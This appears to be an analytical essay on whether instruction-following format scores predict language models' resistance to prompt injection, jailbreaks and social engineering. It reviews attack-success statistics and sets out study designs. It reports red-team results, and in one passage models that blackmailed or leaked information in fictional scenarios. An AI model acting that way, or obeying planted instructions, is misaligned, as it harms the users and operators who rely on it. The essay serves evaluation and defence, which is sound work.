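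Attackers' average success also rose with their own MMLU-Pro scores, and the correlation was strongest for the test's social science sections, such as psychology. Panfilov and colleagues speculate that good attackers draw on psychological insight, as human social engineers do. They also forecast that human attackers will become less effective as models improve. The forecast treats a person as an attacker with a fixed MMLU-Pro score of 89.8%, but, as they acknowledge, people learn from each attempt and reuse successful tricks on new targets.

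### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement probably comes from the different ranges of models tested. Panfilov and colleagues included both models with one billion parameters and some of the best models of 2025. The competition included only strong models, whose capability scores are closer together, so other differences affect the ranking more.

A standard formula gives an idea of the size of this effect. Suppose the correlation across all models is ρ, and the hotel considers only a group whose capability scores are spread u times as widely as in the full set. If the relationship is a straight line with equal scatter everywhere, the correlation within the group is:

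ρu / √(1 − ρ² + ρ²u²)

If the correlation is 0.9 in the full group (ρ = 0.9), it falls to about 0.46 in a subgroup whose scores are only a quarter as spread out (u = 0.25). A format score's correlation would fall in the same way among the leading models.

The tests also require different abilities. To resist a jailbreak, a model has to recognise a harmful request, which safety training covers at length. A planted instruction may involve an action that would be ordinary if the user had requested it, such as marking an email as read.

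But the type of test cannot be the whole explanation, because *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found only a weak relationship for jailbreaks as well. The study combined MMLU and GPQA scores into one measure of capability and compared it with resistance to three jailbreak templates. In the table, a positive number means more capable models resisted better. The first two rows are ordinary correlations and the last two are rank correlations.

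| Test of resistance | Models | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public injection competition | 13 | 0.31 |
| INFUSE | 16 | 0.28 |
| Jailbreak templates, first group | 21 | 0.08 |
| Jailbreak templates, larger group | 41 | 0.34 |

Wang and colleagues used the same fixed templates on every model, while Panfilov and colleagues let capable attackers search for each target's weak point. The second approach is a harder test and may reveal differences that fixed templates miss.

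In the first group, capability did predict success on a set of multi-turn retail tasks, with a rank correlation of 0.60. A hotel that uses the most capable model can therefore expect it to handle ordinary guests well, but has much less reason to expect it to resist the caller's social engineering.

### What separates the families

Capability explains little of the difference among strong models, but the developer may explain some of it. Wang and colleagues adjusted each model's jailbreak resistance for its capability and then grouped the models by developer. Among the seven developers with at least three models each, the developer accounted for roughly 57% of the remaining variation. The team does not claim that this effect is causal, since its capability measure may miss some relevant skills.

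In their results on InjecAgent, a test that plants instructions in the output of an agent's tools, resistance differed far more between OpenAI and Llama models than within either family. The six OpenAI models in the main table resisted between 87% and 94% of the attacks, although their GPQA scores ranged from 40% to 77%. The three Llama models resisted between 31% and 35%, with GPQA scores from 30% to 50%. The Llama model with the highest GPQA score beat GPT-4o mini by ten points on GPQA but was far easier to redirect. These resistance figures exclude answers in an invalid format, which were common for some models.

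The family pattern does not hold for every kind of misuse. AgentHarm tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks on a user's orders. On a scale where 1 is safest, the OpenAI models scored from 0.31 to 0.77 and the Llama models from 0.39 to 0.89. The rank correlation between InjecAgent and AgentHarm scores, calculated across all 18 models in the table, is about −0.24. A model that ignores strangers' instructions may still do whatever its own user asks, such as the person calling the hotel.

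#### Training

Comparing models from different developers cannot show which part of their training made the difference, since the models also differ in data, design and computing power. A better test is to train one model in two ways. INFUSE includes such a test of *Meta-SecAlign* (2025), a method that trains a model specifically to resist prompt injection. On the same 400 combinations of task and attack, this training reduced the attack success rate from 25.8% to 11.5% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 29.6% to 7.8% for Llama 3.3 70B. Each pair of models shares a starting point, so general capability is unlikely to explain the large difference.

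A 70-billion-parameter SecAlign model also took part in the public competition, where people could keep changing their attacks. Dziemian and colleagues count it among the open models that were generally less robust than the Claude and GPT families. Training against injection helps, but its benefit on a fixed set of attacks may overstate how well it works against a determined person. *Meta-SecAlign* presents its GPT-5 results as reference points, not as controlled evidence that one model is more secure than another.

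#### The type of attack

A family's advantage can also depend on what the attacker wants. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, the study of compliance paperwork, the average success rates were:

| Model | Average attack success (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 83.8 |
| GPT-4o | 55.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.7 |

Most types of attack worked on the three small open models more than 83% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 was much safer overall, except against attempts to falsify the content, which worked 45% of the time. Attempts to break its required output format worked only 1% of the time.

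This contrast is relevant to the hotel's two rules. A script that checked only for the right fields would have passed many of the falsified documents.

A model's vulnerability seems to depend much less on the subject matter than on the attacker's aim. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) tested models that sort documents by how well they answer a search. Attack success on general documents accounted for about 94% of the variation in success on specialised ones, and the paper concludes that vulnerability is mainly a property of the model. However, both sets of documents were tested with the same kind of attack. A hotel could reasonably rely on results from a bank's chat assistant if that assistant had faced similar attackers, but it should be wary of results from its own industry that tested only planted commands.

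#### Safeguards around the model

Customers rarely use a model on its own. The developer or the hotel may add instructions, filters or limits on what the assistant can do, so a comparison between products measures the effects of these additions as well as the model.

INFUSE tested several such safeguards on the tasks where attacks worked best. With no safeguard, attacks succeeded 58.2% of the time on average. Telling the agent in the prompt to follow only the user's original instruction, and repeating this after everything the agent read, lowered the rate to 14.3%. Two separate filter models, meant to spot malicious text before the agent saw it, left the rate at about 44%.

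The prompt helped some models more than others. It cut the success rate of attacks against Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the most vulnerable model in the main results, by 68.6 points. Gemini also completed more tasks with the prompt, while Gemma 3 12B completed fewer. The hotel could therefore narrow the gap in vulnerability between the two families with a few lines of text.

One safeguard, which checked each command against a list of permitted actions, raised the success rate of attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 6.5% to 27.1%. The version tested was adapted for an agent that types free-form commands, so the original might do better.

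An agent's vulnerability also depends on the software that runs it. Nguyen and colleagues reran 456 combinations of task and attack that had succeeded, using the same models in two commercial coding tools, Claude Code and Codex CLI. Only 22.4% succeeded again. The models most vulnerable at first were not always the ones on which the most attacks succeeded again, so a ranking of models in one tool may not hold in another.

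### Format scores beside attack scores

No single study ran both a format test and an attack test, but some models appear in separate sources for each. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro are in both Alibaba Cloud's table of format scores and the replay of the competition's attacks. Gemini scored 2.6 points higher than Claude on IFEval and 12.4 points higher on IFBench, but 16% of the replayed attacks worked on Gemini, compared with 2.5% on Claude. The hotel would have picked the more vulnerable model if it had gone by either format score, although the two sources may have run the models with different settings.

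Whether GPT-5's results support the format score as a predictor of resistance to attacks depends on the attack test. GPT-5 was the most reliable of the 46 models that Dong and colleagues tested on reworded format rules. In INFUSE, attacks on it succeeded more often than attacks on 15 of the other 18 models. In the public competition, however, it was among the more robust models and seldom took the harmful action.

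A slightly larger comparison has the same problem. Five models have both a System IFEval score from Mu, Lu and colleagues and two safety scores from Wang and colleagues. The table is only an illustration, since the same name may refer to different versions of a model in the two studies. Higher scores are better in every column.

| Model | System IFEval (%) | Planted instructions resisted, InjecAgent (%) | Safety on harmful tasks, AgentHarm (0 to 1) |
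| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3-mini | 93.8 | 87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o | 78.1 | 90 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o mini | 77.0 | 89 | 0.31 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 73.8 | 76 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.2 | 32 | 0.89 |

The format score has a rank correlation of 0.70 with InjecAgent and −0.30 with AgentHarm, where models with higher format scores tended to score as less safe. Without Llama, both correlations are 0.40. AgentHarm counts it in a model's favor when the model attempts a harmful task and fails, so a small model like Llama may look safe partly because it is less competent.

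With five models, unrelated scores would produce a correlation of at least 0.70 about one time in nine. Larger groups can mislead too. Wang and colleagues' first seven models showed an apparent trade-off between AgentHarm and a test of whether a model can recognise harmless behaviour in an agent's records, with a rank correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they repeatedly drew seven of the 18 models at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of 0.5 or more in either direction.

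Another of their correlations also weakened as they tested more models. They put models in fictional situations where an agent could blackmail someone or leak information, and Mistral Large did so in 85% of its decisions, compared with 1% for o3-mini. Among the first 21 models, the more capable ones tended to behave worse, with a rank correlation of −0.44 between capability and good behaviour. The correlation was −0.16 among 40 models, although they could not rule out that the change was due to chance.

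The correlation of 0.50 between System IFEval and TensorTrust also comes from just seven models. It is the closest available figure to the one the hotel wants, but seven different models might have given a much higher correlation or a negative one.

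## What it would take to show that the score predicts

A correlation describes the models used to compute it, but the hotel wants to know about a model outside that group, perhaps one released last week. A format score therefore predicts resistance only if a rule fitted to some models can estimate the resistance of others with small errors.

To check whether the format score predicts resistance, a researcher leaves one model out and fits a straight line to the rest: predicted resistance = a + b × format score. They use the line to predict the missing model's resistance and record how far off the prediction is. After doing this for every model, they average the errors and compare the result with a baseline that ignores the format score and guesses the average resistance of the remaining models. If the line's average error is no smaller than the baseline's, the format score has not improved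 the predictions.

Mu, Lu and colleagues did not run this check, but their scores for seven models on System IFEval and TensorTrust make it possible. The last two columns show the guesses for TensorTrust:

| Model | TensorTrust, actual | Guess from the other six models | Guess from other developers' models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3-mini | 84.7 | 59 | 58 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 58.6 | 74 | 79 |
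| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B | 51.3 | 70 | 75 |
| GPT-4o | 85.6 | 58 | 53 |
| GPT-4o mini | 71.8 | 60 | 53 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 56.4 | 61 | 69 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 49.3 | 64 | 69 |

The guesses from the other six models are off by 16.9 points on average, compared with 15.3 for the baseline. The format score makes the guesses slightly worse, even though its correlation with TensorTrust is positive. Much of that correlation comes from o3-mini, and the line through the other six models slopes slightly downwards.

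The last column is a harder test because it leaves out every model from the same developer. The average error rises to 22.1 points, and the baseline's rises to 20.7. A correlation of 0.50 doesn't show that format scores can predict resistance, though seven models are too few to rule it out.

Researchers already use checks like this for ordinary benchmarks. *PhyloLM* (2024) predicted models' scores from how closely the models are related. When it left out one family at a time, its predictions accounted for about 48% of the variation between models. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) also left out the entire family of each model it predicted. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) went further and preregistered its predictions for future models, so nobody could adjust the method to fit the results.

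### How little a small sample shows

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that, over many studies, 95% of such ranges contain the true value. For a correlation r from n independent models, the usual method first converts r to a scale on which the error is roughly the same size everywhere:

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with standard error 1 / √(n − 3)

In the public injection competition, r was −0.31 with 13 models. That gives z = −0.32 with a standard error of 0.32. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives −0.94 to 0.30, which converts back to a correlation between −0.74 and 0.29. The same method gives these intervals, though the last is only approximate because it starts from a rank correlation:

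| Correlation | Models | Value | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability and attack success, competition | 13 | −0.31 | −0.74 to 0.29 |
| Capability and attack success, INFUSE | 16 | −0.28 | −0.68 to 0.25 |
| System IFEval and TensorTrust | 7 | 0.50 | −0.41 to 0.91 |

The competition's result is compatible with capable models being anywhere from much harder to somewhat easier to attack. The interval for the format score is so wide that it excludes almost nothing.

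A researcher planning a study can turn the calculation around. Power is the chance that a study detects a relationship of a given strength if it exists. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent models needed is about:

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / z)² + 3

Reliably detecting a true correlation of 0.5 takes about 29 models, and detecting one of 0.3 takes about 85. Wang and colleagues calculated that with their 18 models they could reliably detect only correlations of 0.62 or more. With seven models, the minimum is about 0.89.

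### Why models from one family count for less

These formulas assume that each model is a separate piece of evidence. But models from one developer often share training data, methods and a safety team. Five sizes of Qwen may all score well on format and badly against manipulation for the same reason, in which case the hotel would learn little more from testing a sixth.

Suppose n models come in families of m. Let s₁ be the correlation between members of a family on the format test, and s₂ the same for resistance. When testing whether the two scores are related at all, the models are worth roughly this many independent ones:

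n / (1 + (m − 1) × s₁ × s₂)

If 30 models come from six families of five, and the within-family correlations for the test score and for resistance to social engineering are both 0.7 (an invented figure), the effective sample size is 30/2.96, or about 10. Testing 100 models from each of the six families would raise it only to about 12, so adding developers helps much more than adding models from the same ones.

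Wang and colleagues show how much a single developer can affect a correlation. Their correlation between AgentHarm and the recognition of harmless behaviour was 0.02 with every developer included, but ranged from −0.22 to 0.39 when they left out one developer at a time. They also calculated some intervals by resampling developers instead of models, which accounts for the similarity between models from the same developer.

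Linguists have the same problem, because related languages inherit features from a common ancestor. *Computational Typology* (2025) examined whether two features of grammar tend to occur in the same languages. A statistical model that gave each language family its own component fitted the data far better than one that treated every language as independent.

### Capability, release date and safety effort

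Even a correlation across many model families could have a common cause. More capable models may be better both at counting words and at spotting a false story. Newer models may have been trained more on both. A developer that spends heavily on safety may also spend heavily on everything else, including rule-following.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) developed a way to check for the influence of capability on safety test scores. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning and put every test on the same scale. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests along which the models differed most. It captured about 71% of the variation, and they used each model's value on this combination as its capability score. Finally, they calculated the rank correlation between the models' capability scores and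 their scores on each safety test.

They found a sharp contrast among tests of robustness to attack. They repeated the exercise with image-recognition models, using ordinary accuracy as the capability score. Positive numbers mean that more capable models were more robust:

| Robustness test | Models | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ANLI, questions written to fool earlier models | Language | 0.82 |
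| AdvGLUE, test questions with typos and rewording | Language | 0.66 |
| Jailbreaks written by people | Language | −0.31 |
| Jailbreaks refined by another model | Language | −0.43 |
| Jailbreaks found by an automated search | Language | −0.28 |
| ImageNet-A, naturally confusing photographs | Vision | 0.98 |
| Images altered by a search for errors | Vision | −0.42 |

Ren and colleagues describe this as a difference between static and dynamic tests. The labels don't fit the language results perfectly, because the jailbreaks were also prepared in advance and reused on every model. It may matter more that ANLI and AdvGLUE require a correct answer, so ability helps directly, while a jailbreak tests whether the model will refuse. The hotel's caller belongs with the jailbreaks. The format test probably belongs with the tests of ability, since MT-Bench, which tests how well models respond to users'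 requests over several turns, correlated with capability at 0.79.

A serious objection to this method is that the correlations depend on which models developers happened to release. Newer models tend to be more capable and more heavily safeguarded, so capability and safety could rise together even if capability did nothing for safety. A researcher could also lower a correlation by adding weak models with a lot of safety training. Ren and colleagues recommend rechecking the correlations as training methods change. This seems wise because more capable models did slightly worse against jailbreaks in their 2024 data but slightly better against injections in the recent competition. The attacks differ, and both results could be due to chance, but more safety work on the best models would produce the same reversal.

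#### Removing the effect of capability

A partial correlation shows what remains of a relationship after a researcher takes a third variable into account. For format score f, resistance r and capability c:

partial correlation = (r_fr − r_fc × r_rc) / √((1 − r_fc²) × (1 − r_rc²))

Suppose format scores have a correlation of 0.5 with resistance, which looks promising. Suppose capability has a correlation of 0.8 with format and 0.6 with resistance. Then:

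(0.5 − 0.8 × 0.6) / √(0.36 × 0.64) = 0.02 / 0.48 ≈ 0.04

Almost nothing is left. A hotel that already knew each model's capability would learn practically nothing more from the format score.

The result depends heavily on the 0.6. Among strong models, the correlation between capability and resistance has been closer to 0.3. Using 0.3 instead gives a partial correlation of 0.45, so capability would explain only a little of the original 0.5. A format score could then be useful, although adjusting for capability would not rule out other common causes.

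Safety effort may be the most important of these causes. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the British government's AI Security Institute, found little relation between capability and robustness to human attackers (R² = 0.097). It concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on the effort and resources put into them. In one comparison, an expert needed 10 minutes to find a jailbreak for one system that worked on a wide range of biological misuse requests. The same task took over seven hours for a system released six months later.

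Safety effort is harder to adjust for than capability because developers don't publish a score for it. A study could use rough substitutes, namely each model's release date, its developer, and whether the developer says it trained the model to resist manipulation.

A format score can be useful for predicting resistance to social engineering even if the two are related only through a shared cause. But it has to predict resistance in models from developers the researchers haven't tested, and it will stop working if a developer improves how well a model follows format rules without also improving its resistance.

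Nguyen and colleagues found that models that took more steps to finish ordinary tasks were also easier to attack, with a correlation of about 0.50. Within a single model, the correlation between the number of steps and attack success was about zero. The number of steps may therefore help to identify vulnerable models, but the correlation across models isn't evidence that cutting steps would make a model safer.

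### Ceilings and noise

Poor tests can also hide a real relationship. Leading models' IFEval scores cluster near the maximum, and Wang and colleagues had the same problem when testing jailbreaks. With a single jailbreak template, 11 of 22 models refused every request, and the results had a correlation of 0.50 with AgentHarm after adjusting for capability. With three templates, no model had a perfect score, and the correlation was 0.72.

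Noise has a similar effect. Call the share of the variation in a test's scores that reflects real differences between models its reliability. If the errors in two tests are unrelated, then:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

IFEval has 541 prompts, so a model that passes 93% of them has a standard error of about 1.1 points. The six leading models in Alibaba Cloud's launch table have a standard deviation of only 1.3 points. Up to two-thirds of the variance between them could therefore be noise, though probably less, because all the models answered the same prompts. If an attack test makes 100 attempts on each model and about 10% succeed, the standard error is 3 points. If the models' true rates have a standard deviation of 4 points, the test's reliability is then 16/(16 + 9) = 0.64.

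With these figures, a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as:

0.6 × √(0.33 × 0.64) ≈ 0.28

Detecting a correlation of 0.6 takes about 20 independent models, while detecting one of 0.28 takes about 100. Making the format test harder and running more attack attempts would therefore be easier than finding 80 more models, which may not exist.

Attack results are noisy. Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks which had already succeeded often failed when repeated on the same model. More attempts reduce this noise but don't correct a biased grader. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) scored the same outputs with eight methods for judging harmful answers, and in one comparison the choice of method changed which model looked more robust.

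Tests can also correlate weakly because they measure different behaviour. This was the case for several tests that Wang and colleagues split in half. The halves of each test agreed almost perfectly, with an estimated reliability of at least 0.96, so noise doesn't explain why the tests ranked models differently.

*SSP-Bench* (2026) compared a benchmark of newly generated attacks with a combined score from nine existing safety tests and found a rank correlation of −0.04. Some of the nine tested whether a model refuses harmful requests, as the new benchmark did, while others tested whether it can moderate content. With only the refusal tests, the correlation was 0.85. The hotel should therefore be suspicious of any single "safety score", whether or not it seems to support the format test.

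### A study that could settle the question

The most informative study would test the same rules in three conditions. For the hotel, it might look like this:

| Condition | Rule: short answers in JSON | Rule: never give out an access code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calm | A guest asks about parking | A guest asks about check-in, with the code in the booking record |
| Plain conflict | A guest asks for a long answer in prose | A guest asks for the code |
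| Layered manipulation | A caller builds up a false story about why the format must change | A caller builds up a false story about why he needs the code |

The hotel wants to know whether a model's score on calm format tests (top middle cell) predicts whether it protects the code under manipulation (bottom right). The other cells would show where a prediction fails. If calm format scores predict which models keep the format rule under manipulation but not which protect the code, the kind of rule matters. If the scores predict behaviour in a plain conflict but not under manipulation, models probably differ in how well they judge the story they are told. A real study would need dozens of rules of each kind, and calm tests hard enough that the models score differently.

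The study would also need models from as many developers as possible. The larger group of models that Wang and colleagues tested came from 12 organisations. If members of a family resemble each other as closely as in the example above, models from 12 developers would count as at most about 24 independent ones, however many were tested. A study of that size could reliably detect only a correlation of about 0.54 or more. A weaker relationship might remain uncertain for years because too few companies build models.

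Every model should face the same attacker under the same limits. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparing success rates makes sense only if the tests share a clear threat model, including the attacker's goals and constraints and what counts as success. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures robustness by how much computing power an attack needs. Its rankings on two sets of harmful requests were almost identical, with rank correlations of at least 0.98, so measuring effort can give consistent results. Human attackers should have a fixed amount of time, since seven hours of expert work is a very different test from ten minutes.

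The test also needs honest guests and staff, to catch over-refusal. A simple resistance score averages the share of attacks resisted and the share of legitimate requests completed, so an assistant that refuses everyone scores 50%. The main score of R-Judge, a test of whether models recognise unsafe behaviour in records of AI agents, doesn't guard against blanket answers in this way. Wang and colleagues found that answering "unsafe" every time would score 0.69. Five of the 21 models they tested did worse, although all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent.

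Before seeing the results, the researchers should publish their prediction rule. They would then leave out one developer's models at a time, predict the results for those models, and compare the errors of three methods: guessing the average, using capability alone, and using capability together with the format score. The format score is worth having only if adding it to capability clearly reduces the errors. As a final check, they could publish predictions for models not yet released.

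### What the hotel could do with an imperfect predictor

Even if the study found only a moderate correlation, the hotel might save some work by running the format test first. Suppose it has 100 candidate models, of which 20 resist manipulation well enough. It keeps the 50 with the highest format scores and gives them the expensive attack test in random order until one passes. If both scores follow a bell curve, the approximate results are:

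| Correlation between the scores | Resistant models among the 50 | Average attack tests needed to find one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 (20%) | 5.0 |
| 0.1 | 11 (22%) | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 16 (31%) | 3.2 |

With a correlation of 0.5, the hotel saves about two attack tests and rejects four good models, though losing those models hardly matters if it needs only one. Skipping two tests can be a substantial saving. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a tester needs 299 independent attempts without a failure to rule out a failure rate of 1% with 95% confidence. Weak models would usually fail long before the 299th attempt, so the hotel would save fewer than 600 attempts.

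If the hotel skips the attack test and picks one of the 50 models at random, there is still about a 69% chance that the caller can manipulate the model. Even the model with the highest format score of all 100 would have about a one-in-three chance of being vulnerable.

Among leading models, the format test may not even save the hotel work. Suppose it passes 95% of the 20 resistant models and 90% of the other 80. Then 91 of the 100 models pass, and only 19 of those (21%) are resistant. That is barely higher than the 20% among all 100 models, so the hotel learns almost nothing from a supplier's pass.

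Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, compares such tests to the substitute measures that doctors use in drug trials. A substitute measure can support a claim about the real outcome only if it predicts that outcome in the patients concerned. So a correlation found among small open models would not justify using format scores to choose between the newest commercial ones. The correlation could also weaken once buyers rely on it, because developers can train directly on the format test and raise their scores without changing how their models treat the caller.
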